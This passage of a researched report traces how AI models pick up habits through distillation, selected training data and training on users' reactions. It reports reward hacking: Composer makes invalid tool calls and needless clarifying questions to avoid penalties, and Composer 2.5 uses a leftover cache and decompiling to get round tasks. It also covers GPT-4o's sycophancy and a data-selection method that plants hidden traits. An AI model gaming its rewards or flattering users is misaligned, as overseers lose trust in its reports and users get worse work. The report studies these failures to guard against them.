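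The teacher and student don't strictly need to share a starting point for a trait to transfer, but sharing one matters a great deal when the student is trained only on numbers. The largest rise between Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor data order was 61 points, so strong transfer is occasionally possible without either. The strongest cases in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's language.

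Results differed with soft labels, where students wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied probabilities for each next word. Animal preferences passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and students identical to their teacher had no consistent advantage. The text never mentioned the animal, but the teacher could still assign its name a higher probability. When the team excluded animal names from the comparison, transfer fell sharply, and it almost disappeared between Pythia models of different sizes.

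The risk of passing on traits is greater when a developer distils its own older model into a new one, because it has the older model's output probabilities, whereas a rival copying a chatbot from outside often has only its text. The recipe Lambert described, in which one final model learns to match a set of specialists, could use these probabilities. A specialist trained on sales might then pass on its habits even through training data about something else.

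Tang and colleagues also found that transfer depended on how much pretraining the student had received. They repeated the soft-label experiment with versions of Pythia saved at different points in pretraining. A student saved after 2,000 of the 143,000 steps acquired almost none of the teacher's preference, even when that preference was strong, but a student saved after 4,000 steps did acquire it. In the number experiments, strong transfer appeared only in students saved much later. If larger models behave similarly, business records used early in pretraining would have little hidden effect, but the same records could have more if added near the end.

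Other work suggests that the effect is easily disrupted. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, link it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their experiments on Qwen models, transfer was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer in a small Pythia model when they trained all the weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation.

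A second finding by Nief and colleagues matters more for firms. They used Qwen's standard opening instructions while training a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When asked about its favourite animal, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with those instructions and 13% without them, compared with 9% before training with the instructions present. Firms that build on a model write their own instructions, so a hidden trait may stay dormant in most of their products.

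A trait may also change as it passes from teacher to student. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that student models sometimes develop a preference similar, but not identical, to the teacher's. A developer that tests a student only for the teacher's habit of giving assurances it hasn't checked might therefore miss a new tendency to exaggerate savings.

### Hidden effects of choosing records

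A developer can also give a model a hidden trait by choosing among existing records. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this with preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected answer.

The method scores each pair of preferred and rejected answers by how much more a model favors the preferred one when given an instruction such as "play down drawbacks". If the model assigns the preferred answer twice the probability of the rejected one without the instruction, and three times with it, the pair's score is log 3 − log 2, or about 0.41. The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs and trains a student on them without the instruction.

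Each pair pushes the student only slightly in the direction of the instruction, but the effect adds up over thousands of pairs. Examples that Aden-Ali and colleagues selected from ordinary datasets made models acquire particular preferences, take on a different persona, or reply in a language absent from the data. According to MIT lecture notes of the same title by Syla and Li (2026), the team first removed examples directly related to the target behaviour. A person or a second model checking the remaining examples one by one could find nothing wrong with them.

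The same selected examples worked on models with different architectures, and Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences crossed between model families in filtered natural-language text. This weakens the idea that a new base model can pick up only visible traits. However, these experiments fine-tuned existing models, and the selection was designed to find a hidden signal. A developer that keeps the conversations that ended in a sale is also selecting examples, but its filter might favour only a weak hidden trait, or none.

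### Copying between companies

Developers' terms of service commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the developers' model outputs. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and said that they broke its terms and regional restrictions. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs.

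Constantin's (2026) *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* reports that in June, Anthropic told US senators that the Chinese company Alibaba's AI laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a later figure of over 151 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts between May and July. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures could count some exchanges twice.

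In an advisory on 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of model distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole. A count of exchanges also can't show how much of the text was used in training or how it affected the resulting models.

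Alibaba had not responded to Anthropic's accusations when Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* for the Chinese newspaper Global Times. They quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a widely adopted technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic also calls distillation widely used and legitimate, and says that leading developers routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models, so the two sides disagree more about consent than about the method.

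This channel may follow success more closely than the others, because few companies would go to such trouble to copy a model that works badly. A failing firm's customer records, by contrast, might still enter training because they were cheap. The copiers seem to have wanted Claude's abilities. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of a news report, lists coding, data analysis, tool use and reasoning as targets. The copiers would not have sought out a soothing manner with clinics, but any such manner in Claude's answers could have been copied along with the code.

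Most of this copying would also transmit how Claude responds to the copiers' own questions, which may not resemble how it behaves inside a thriving firm. Some methods in ClawBeat's summary come closer to using business records, such as secretly sending customers' requests to Claude and buying transcripts of users' conversations from resellers.

Copying can also spread a trait beyond one developer's customers. A clinic that dislikes how one model talks can switch to another developer's model, but switching helps less if that model was trained on the first one's answers. When the developer of the copy publishes its weights, other firms can build products on it, much as the maker of the coding tool Cursor has built on an open Chinese model. Those firms' variants then share a starting model, so hidden traits can pass between them more easily.

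### Agent traces and a forum for agents

Firms can also share or sell their models' output openly. The maths-tutoring company that sold fifty thousand lessons would be an example, and a buyer might check only whether the mathematics was right. Having a model rewrite existing textbooks would not remove the risk of passing on traits, because Blank and colleagues found that steering vectors also pass through paraphrases.

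An agent trace is a fuller record that lists the steps an AI agent took, including its searches, its use of tools and the results. Traces are valuable for training because they show how to finish a long task, and they can also reveal habits that can't be seen in a conversation. For example, an agent on a sales call might assure a customer that a booking system will work with an old database. Only the trace would show whether the agent opened the specification first. A developer could use it to select the calls on which the agent had checked and discard the rest.

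Agents have also begun to publish their own writing. In *Into the mist*, published in February 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote about Moltbook, a forum like Reddit where AI agents post and reply. He asked what would happen if someone selected the posts that led to rich discussion or to "provable real world problem solving" and turned the site into a training environment for future systems. He also asked what would happen when the resulting models joined the forum.

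The answer probably depends on which of the two filters the developer uses. Posts that demonstrably solved a problem resemble the plans that a checking program approved in Corrêa and colleagues' experiment. Selecting for rich discussion is closer to selecting for engagement, and false or outrageous posts can provoke replies too. The big posts Clark saw included cryptocurrency scams and an analysis of what the top ten posts had in common. A model trained on the posts that got the most replies would have learned to attract replies before it joined the forum, and its posts could dominate the next round of data.

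Hidden transfer seems less likely here than visible imitation, because the agents on the forum run on different models. One post described switching from Claude to Kimi, a Chinese model. A new model would share its starting weights with at most some of the agents, but it could learn an obvious style of boasting from all of them.

### Filters and later training

The easiest of several ways for a developer to stop an unwanted trait from passing to a student model is to generate the synthetic data with an unrelated model. This greatly reduced hidden transfer in the number experiments, but it did not protect consistently with soft labels.

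Filtering works best on traits that a reader can see, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. A filter that judges examples one at a time is especially weak against signals spread thinly over thousands of examples.

Checking a whole dataset at once is more promising. Tang and colleagues made artificial sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, these still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, and a developer could find that kind of signal by counting. In OLMo, they produced only 5% to 36%, so the rest of the transfer must come from subtler patterns. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents a method of searching for a written instruction that reflects the hidden trait in a dataset. The method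 recovered fitting instructions from the kind of selected preference data that Aden-Ali and colleagues used, even when the student was a different model. A developer could run such a search on a batch of sales records before training on them, and read the instruction it finds.

Changing the training method has had mixed results. Kitkana and Arora tried a published technique that restricts how far the student can move from its original behaviour early in training, then gradually loosens the restriction. The student still recognised 49% of digits, compared with 55% without the technique, because it caught up as the restriction loosened. Removing the harmful part of every training step worked, but they could do that only because they knew exactly which trait to look for.

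The developer can also correct the model afterwards. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the score, but the improvement did not carry over to separate audits. By analogy, training a model to list drawbacks on sales calls might correct its behaviour only on those calls. Teaching it why buyers need to know about drawbacks might also lead it to mention them when a hospital asks for a comparison of two scanners.

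### Tracing copies with watermarks

Hidden signals can also help show where a model's training data came from. To watermark text, a developer uses a secret key and the words just before each new word to split the vocabulary in half. The model then slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can count the favoured words and find more than the 50% expected in text without a watermark.

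A student trained on enough of this text can learn the same slight bias, and the owner of the key can look for it in the student's own writing. Suppose 5,200 of 10,000 words are favoured ones. If the student had never seen watermarked text, the count should be about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The result is four standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. The owner should count each repeated phrase only once, because repeats add no new evidence.

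Syla and Li suggest that a company could use subliminal effects to watermark its datasets. A firm might select its published examples so that models trained on them develop a slight preference for larches. It could then ask a rival's model about trees and compare the answers with those of models known not to have been trained on the data.

A positive result would show that the firm's data had probably reached the model, which is the third of the five links, but it would not show whether the model had also picked up the firm's sales habits. If each firm had its own watermark, a developer could also estimate which firm's records had most influenced its next model. This would work best for the largest suppliers, because the watermark of a firm that wrote one word in every hundred thousand would probably be too faint to detect.

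## Products whose models are trained on their users' reactions

Some companies already train the models in their products on what customers do with the output. One is Cursor, which sells an AI tool for writing software. Its own model, Composer, is an agent that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer on its users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

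### From a programmer's reaction to a reward

Developers usually train coding models in simulated projects, where a program can test the code. Jackson and colleagues point out that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who tells the model what to do, so their method uses real people instead.

Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from sessions with the current version of Composer. Cursor's software converts what users did in those sessions into rewards, and training adjusts all the model's weights accordingly. The company then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the new version is not significantly worse on any test, Cursor releases it and starts collecting reactions to it.

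The speed has a technical purpose. The current version of a model might not give the same answer as an old version, so reactions to the old answer are a poor guide to what the current version should change. According to Jackson and colleagues, training on older data is harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. It ran the test in Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

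| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but it's hard to tell how much they matter. Cursor doesn't say whether the 2.28% rise in edits that stayed in the code is relative or in percentage points. If 70% stayed before, a relative rise would bring that to 71.6%, and a percentage-point rise to 72.3%. Cursor also doesn't give the starting level or the number of users, or report whether users who got the new version were more likely to keep paying.

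### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work. To read a file or run a command, it has to make a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Discarding an example changes what the model learns. When an honest attempt at a hard task fails, training makes such attempts less likely and the alternatives more likely. Training discouraged every kind of failure except broken calls, which were discarded. Cursor fixed the problem by counting them as bad examples. A developer that discarded all sales calls without a recorded outcome from its training data could make the same mistake, and its next model might learn to end difficult calls without an outcome.

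The second trick was harder to spot. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never discouraged further questions. Without a change, the share of responses with an edit would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

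Neither trick required the model to deceive anyone in words. An agent that asks an unnecessary question can seem careful, so a customer might not think to complain.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users rate its answers, and their ratings may have helped make it noticeably more sycophantic for a few days in 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the change, which came from an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

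OpenAI trains its models using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

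An example with made-up scores shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 20% of the reward, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. Users' tastes are the same in both cases, and only the developer's choice of weights has changed.

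The update mostly did well in OpenAI's pre-release tests, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive reactions, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

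The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which are part of the scaffold. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began the full repair, replacing the weights with those of the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unreliable personality, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations. It made these promises on 2 May, so they are evidence of what the company thought had gone wrong, but not that the new process works.

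OpenAI's account also leaves the cause uncertain. The company called it an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It reported no comparison with the same update trained without the ratings. The case involves only OpenAI's own product, so it doesn't show a habit passing from one firm to another.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more incentive to cheat but also makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users with work to do are "less forgiving", so every attempted trick becomes something like a bug report. The researchers add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward by definition means a better model.

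GPT-4o is a bad example for this argument, because real users in the A/B test preferred the worse model. The definition doesn't help either, because the question is whether the reward captures what users want. A thumbs-up records what someone liked at that moment. A person who is told that their business plan is brilliant may want a sound business much more than a compliment, but they can only rate the compliment.

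The argument works better for code. If an edit makes a program crash, the programmer has an immediate reason to undo it, however politely the agent presented it. But even there, Cursor credits its own monitoring for catching the needless questions. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that this later version also found ways around its tasks in simulated training. Asked to rebuild a deleted function, it found a leftover cache file and worked out the function's signature from it. Another time, it decompiled a Java program to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor's monitoring tools caught these tricks with no users involved, so simulated training is less vulnerable to them than the argument suggests.

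The GPT-4o case does support a weaker version of the claim. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals that revealed the problem within two days of the full release. Many people using the model in their own ways exposed a fault that ratings from a small test had hidden. Widespread use probably works best at exposing conspicuous faults, as this one was. The sales agency's unchecked assurances would be harder to catch, because the clinic would be satisfied for the first six weeks.

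### Engagement with Meta's chat characters

Users of Meta's chat characters mostly want company or entertainment, so a bad answer causes no obvious failure, such as a program crashing. Nie and colleagues describe what happened as the developer pursued engagement over many months and 15 versions of the underlying model, including what it had to correct.

Meta's paper reports two measures of engagement. Breadth is the share of days on which the average user engages. Depth is the average amount of engagement among people who engaged at least once during the week-long test, so it can rise when light users leave. Suppose five people chat for an hour and five for ten minutes, for an average of 35 minutes. If the five light users quit, the average rises to 60 minutes, although total time falls from 350 minutes to 300. Breadth would fall in this case, so it helps that Meta reports both. The version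 with the largest gain in breadth also gained 11.2% in depth.

Version 12 of Meta's chat model was the one version that failed with the public. Breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Meta's reward model, which imitates human raters, rated version 12's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. The chat model had learned to give answers that the reward model rated highly but people didn't care for, including answers with a sudden increase in emojis. Meta now treats a very high win rate on real users' conversations as a warning and tries to keep it below 65%, ideally around 60%.

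Meta also found several reasons not to train directly on predictions of users' reactions:

- People often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the predictions favour long answers over questions.
- They tend to give it at the end of a conversation, amid thanks and good wishes, so the predictions favour flattery.
- Some kinds of chat, such as romantic role-play, have a different balance of positive and negative reactions, so a reward model can score the topic instead of the answer.
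- A user's mood earlier in the conversation can affect the score of the latest reply.

A chat model trained on thumbs-up ratings would ask too few questions, the reverse of Cursor's Composer, which asked too many because its reward never penalised them. Question-asking could therefore spread or disappear depending on which user reaction a company happens to record.

A habit can become more common in a model's answers even when the developer hides it from the scoring. In a small experiment, Meta removed all emojis from the text before its reward model scored it, so the reward model could not prefer them. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the chat model's tendency to imitate the earlier turns of a conversation. Hitchhiking is another possible explanation, because answers that scored well for other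 reasons may also have contained more emojis.

Version 7 also did worse than the Llama model it started from on some unrelated tasks. Its score fell from 68.0% to 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, and from 86.0% to 66.6% on one programming test. Meta trained that version before the public launch, using paid annotators and internal testers, so these losses came from specialising in chat rather than from the public's reactions. Later versions refused fewer harmless requests and lectured people less. The share of answers with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Meta counts this as an improvement, but the figure doesn't measure whether some of that cheerfulness replaced things users needed to hear.

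Like Cursor, Meta found that fresh data from its own model worked best. Training on prompts from the latest version's conversations gave 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from earlier versions. This may limit one way that successful firms could shape new models. If a firm's agents run on one developer's model, another developer can still use the agents' records as examples to imitate, but the records should be less useful for this kind of reward training.

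### How these signals differ from business success

Each signal leaves out something that a business would eventually notice.

| Signal | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Kept edit | The agent's code is still in the project | A security hole that someone finds months later |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | The user complains in the conversation | People who give up without complaining |
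| Thumbs-up | The user liked an answer enough to react | Errors the user can't see, and the views of people who never rate |
| Continued chat | The user writes again within ten minutes | People who left because they had what they needed |
| Breadth and depth | How often and how much people use the product | Regret, harm and the cost of serving them |

Most of these signals arrive quickly. Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work for several hours before returning to the user, who will then judge a finished result. This feedback would be less frequent but would better reflect what the customer is paying for. It would still come long before the customer knew whether the software had made any money.

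Training on these signals gives heavy users far more influence than other customers, regardless of profit. Suppose two programmers each pay Cursor $20 a month. One runs the agent all day and produces thousands of reactions, while the other tries it twice but keeps paying. The second is almost certainly more profitable for Cursor, but the first supplies nearly all the training data the two generate. Similarly, a start-up that is spending its savings to build an app may shape Composer more than a profitable dental chain that rarely needs new code.

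Training on reactions therefore bypasses the first two of the five links. A habit that users like can become more common in the next version even if it loses the company money. A habit that keeps the company in business can have no effect on the next version if users' reactions don't reflect it. Good products and good businesses tend to go together. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) put Cursor's reported annualised revenue near $2.6 billion in June. But Cursor also sells access to other developers' models, so that figure doesn't measure how much its customers value what Composer learned from their reactions.

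Of the three companies, Meta gives the fullest evidence. It reports confidence intervals and a version that failed, and it says that model updates account for only part of its growth in engagement. Even so, all three companies chose what to measure and what to publish. If another company had tried live training without success and not published the result, outsiders would not know. Outsiders also cannot inspect the conversations to see whether the users who stayed longer or complained less were better off.

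### Where Composer's lessons go

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor chose it after comparing several models on coding knowledge and related skills. Cursor trained its copy further on a large amount of code and then used reinforcement learning in simulated sessions.

Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's engineers, compared with 36.0% for Kimi. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7% with Cursor's scaffold. These gains came mainly from training on new code and simulated tasks, so they are weak evidence of how much the model learned from customers' reactions.

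Cursor's training did not change Moonshot's copy of Kimi K2.5. A law firm that downloads the model gets it as Moonshot released it, including any habits it may have picked up from Claude if Anthropic's accusations of distillation are right. Only Cursor's customers get Composer's improvements unless Cursor publishes the weights or the data, somebody copies Composer's outputs, or Cursor supplies the data to a developer.

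The effects of live training may not carry over fully to the next Composer. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the training as starting again from Kimi's open weights. If so, Composer 2.5 would keep what live training taught Composer 2 only through the data and rewards that Cursor reused. This resembles the version of the worked model in which every release starts from the same place and a trait levels off.

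Composer 2.5 also shows how a company can deliberately train an instruction into a model's weights. When the model makes a mistake partway through a long task, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a reminder of the available tools. Cursor then trains the model without the hint to match the token probabilities it produces with the hint, so it should behave as if the hint were there. Cursor used this method for coding style and communication as well as for errors. The sales agency could use it to train a model to mention the integration work or to leave it out.

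### Cursor's data in Grok

In 2026, Cursor's data reached a developer of base models. In April, Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX, which had recently merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Cursor explained that a shortage of computing power was holding back its training. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reports that SpaceX could either buy the company later in the year or pay $10 billion for their joint work.

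The first result, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Cursor had trained it jointly with SpaceXAI, as the AI unit is now called. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* states that training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which capture how developers work and how agents interact with their code and tools. The acquisition closed only in August (Cursor, 2026), so the model was trained on this data while Cursor was still a separate company.

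This is the closest known case to the second and third links. Cursor was growing fast, and its popularity had given it an enormous stock of records that helped train a model other firms can pay to use. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the next version, released on 12 August, received further training on anonymised Cursor workflow data. SpaceXAI sells that version directly and through services such as OpenRouter and Databricks, and it is the default in the company's add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. An accountant using the Excel add-in may therefore be using a model trained partly on programmers' Cursor sessions.

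Nobody has shown that Grok 4.6 picked up a particular habit from the Cursor data. It scored higher than Grok 4.5 on coding tests, but SpaceXAI had also trained it for longer, improved the training method and added other data. The sycophancy results in the model card describe the finished model unless otherwise noted, so they don't isolate the effect of the Cursor data. To measure that effect, SpaceXAI would have to train a second version without the data.

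This is hard to judge without such a comparison. For example, a copy of Cursor's source code was accidentally included in the training data for Grok 4.5 and gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. Cursor knew which data had been included and which test they affected, but still called the exact impact unclear. A slight change in how candidly the model reports problems would be much harder to trace.

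If Grok 4.5 did pick up habits from Cursor's users, those habits could have passed to Grok 4.6 in several ways. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), a disclosure for the European market that also covers Grok 4.6, states that the company developed Grok 4.6 from the Grok 4.5 checkpoint, so it started with Grok 4.5's weights. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* adds that Grok 4.5 wrote new versions of the fine-tuning examples and that automatic checks then removed the problematic ones. Those examples could have pulled Grok 4.6 back towards habits that its earlier training had weakened. The new Cursor records could also have reinforced those habits.

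Grok 4.7 broke the first of these connections, because the companies trained it from a new, larger base model. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* also says that they trained it to understand the scaffold of Grok Bot, SpaceXAI's personal assistant. A firm that helps train a shared model can therefore fit it to its own product, an advantage that rivals renting the same weights don't get. Here the advantage came from deliberate training, and supplying a lot of data would not automatically produce it.

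In the weeks before Grok Bot launched in August, engineers at Cursor, which had helped to develop it, discovered a potential problem. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports on the inquiry that followed. Other developers also have a stake in Cursor's data, because its customers use their models too. IDC (2026) describes a dispute in which OpenAI was concerned that its models' outputs inside Cursor could help to train Grok. If such outputs did enter the training data, some of the habits Grok picked up through Cursor may have started in a competitor's model.

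## Whose business records reach model developers

Cursor's records reached a base model because Cursor had become a partner of the model's developer, which later bought Cursor. Few firms are that close to a developer. Whether other firms' records reach one depends mostly on the terms of service they accept and on whether they sell their records. In the worked model, the sales agency's habit spread because the agency was thriving and so had the most data weight. Contracts and sales of records often break this link between success and data weight, and they can reverse it, so that less successful firms have more weight.

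### Consumer accounts and business accounts

Developers usually treat a business's records differently from an individual's. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking people on Claude's consumer plans whether it could train future models on their chats and coding sessions (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025).

| Claude account | Can Anthropic train on new conversations? | How long does it keep them? |
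|---|---|---|
| Free, Pro or Max, with the training setting on | Yes, including coding sessions in Claude Code | Five years |
| Free, Pro or Max, with the setting off | Generally no | 30 days |
| Business, government, education or API | The new terms don't apply | The new terms don't apply |

The exemption in the last row also covers firms that use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Existing consumer users had until 8 October 2025 to choose, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude.

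Anthropic describes the setting as a choice that users control. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic previously trained on such data only if a user switched the setting on, and now it may do so unless the user switches it off. Even when the setting is off, Anthropic may process conversations that users report as feedback or that need a safety review.

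Other developers made a similar distinction. In 2025, OpenAI could train on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out, but it did not train on API traffic unless the customer opted in. Google could use prompts and answers from the free version of its Gemini API to improve its products, but not those from the paid version. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic still said they don't train on enterprise customers' data by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*.

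Under rules like these, growth can take a firm out of the training data. Suppose the sales agency began as one person with a Claude Pro account and the training setting on. Anthropic could train on every e-mail Claude drafted. After its tenth client, the agency moves to a business plan. It now has twenty times as many conversations, but none of the new ones enter the training data. A struggling competitor still on its Pro account keeps supplying data.

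The five-year retention period also lets a developer train several generations of models on the same conversation. Corrêa and colleagues' proof implies that saved successes can pull a model back towards habits it has lost, so a long archive may make those habits harder to remove.

### Ways round the business exemption

A firm's records can still reach a developer if its staff use their own accounts. When a hospital buyer pastes a supplier's quotation into a personal Claude account, the consumer terms apply, regardless of the terms of the hospital's own contract. This probably happens most at firms that ban AI tools or provide poor ones, and both kinds can be doing well or badly.

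Some firms choose to share their records. In 2025, OpenAI gave some API customers a free daily allowance in exchange for permission to use their prompts and outputs. Free use is worth most to start-ups that are short of money, so an offer like this could bring in more data from new or struggling firms than from profitable ones.

Business records can also reach model developers through software vendors, because many firms keep their invoices, contracts and customer lists in rented software. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026) argues that if an agreement lets a vendor use customers' data to "improve" or "enhance" its products, the vendor may be able to train AI models on that data unless the customer has negotiated a limit. It cites data from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts, in which 92% of AI contracts claimed more rights over customers'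 data than the service required, compared with a market average of 63%.

The extra rights can cover uses other than training, such as competitive intelligence, so the 92% is not the share of vendors that train on their customers' data. A vendor that does train on it may only be improving a small model of its own, so the customers' habits, like Composer's lessons, would not automatically reach a base model. Firms with good lawyers are also more likely to negotiate a limit on these rights, so the records that reach developers this way may come disproportionately from firms with little bargaining power.

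### Why a thriving firm has most to lose

Removing names from records protects the people in them, but it may not protect the firm. *Customer data for AI use* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of a manufacturer that lets a technology provider train on twenty years of equipment failure records. A rival would gain little from learning about a single breakdown, but it could gain a great deal from learning that a certain combination of vibration, temperature and maintenance history predicts a breakdown three weeks ahead. That pattern remains in the data even after the provider removes every name and serial number.

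Brown calls the result a "knowledge leak". The shared AI system gets better at spotting the same problems for everyone, including the rival, which never sees the manufacturer's files. Many contracts say that the customer owns its data and that the vendor must delete it when the agreement ends. These clauses give the customer little protection once the vendor has trained a shared model on the data, because deleting the files doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

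This gives firms very different reasons to share. Suppose the early-warning method saves the manufacturer $4 million a year that its rivals lose to breakdowns. If the shared model gives the rivals half of that saving, the manufacturer's lead shrinks by $2 million a year. A competitor with no such method loses no advantage by sharing its records, and it gains from the better model. A firm in liquidation has no lead to protect, and it has creditors to repay.

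Economists call this pattern adverse selection. At any price, the firms most willing to sell their records are those that lose least by selling, just as owners of good used cars keep them off the market. A buyer can reduce the problem by paying more for better records, but only if it can tell which records are better before buying.

Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia, Palantir and other large customers have restricted the use of advanced AI models. Some companies limit which models their staff can use and for which tasks, because they fear that developers will train on their intellectual property. The worry arose partly because a June 2026 change lets Anthropic retain customers' data from its flagship Fable model. Anthropic says it does this only to check for misuse. Both developers also collect metadata (information about how customers use a service) from these firms,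 but not for training.

These firms fear losing know-how, but a habit such as soothing buyers doesn't look like that to them. A successful agency might guard its pricing formula and list of prospects but let a vendor use its ordinary e-mails to clinics, because it sees nothing valuable in them. A shared model trained on those e-mails could then learn the agency's way of dealing with buyers.

### The records of a bankrupt airline

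The clearest public example of a developer buying business records is Google's purchase of data from Spirit Airlines, a failed American carrier. Spirit stopped flying in May 2026 during its second bankruptcy and auctioned its internal records on 14 August. Google won with a bid of $10 million. It said the data "can be helpful in improving our products and AI models" (Bomey, 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*).

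PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, reviewed the schedule in the court filings row by row. The table lists some of the main items.

| Included after de-identification | Excluded |
|---|---|
| 100 million e-mails from 80,000 accounts, dating from 2018 | 97.5 million customer profiles |
| 500 million Microsoft Teams records | Records of 50.2 million loyalty-programme members |
| About 30 million lines of code, with reviews and a history of changes | 15.8 million customer chat sessions |
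| 190 million booking records and 7.5 billion transactions | 30.9 million recorded calls |
| 3 billion records of moving passengers to other flights after disruption | 1.4 million survey responses from customers |
| Employee, payroll and training records | Complaints and requests for disability services |

De-identification means removing or changing details that could link a record to a person. The sale also included board presentations, litigation files, fuel and maintenance records, and billions of observations of competitors' fares. Even if the entire price is assigned to the e-mails and Teams records, Google paid less than two cents for each one.

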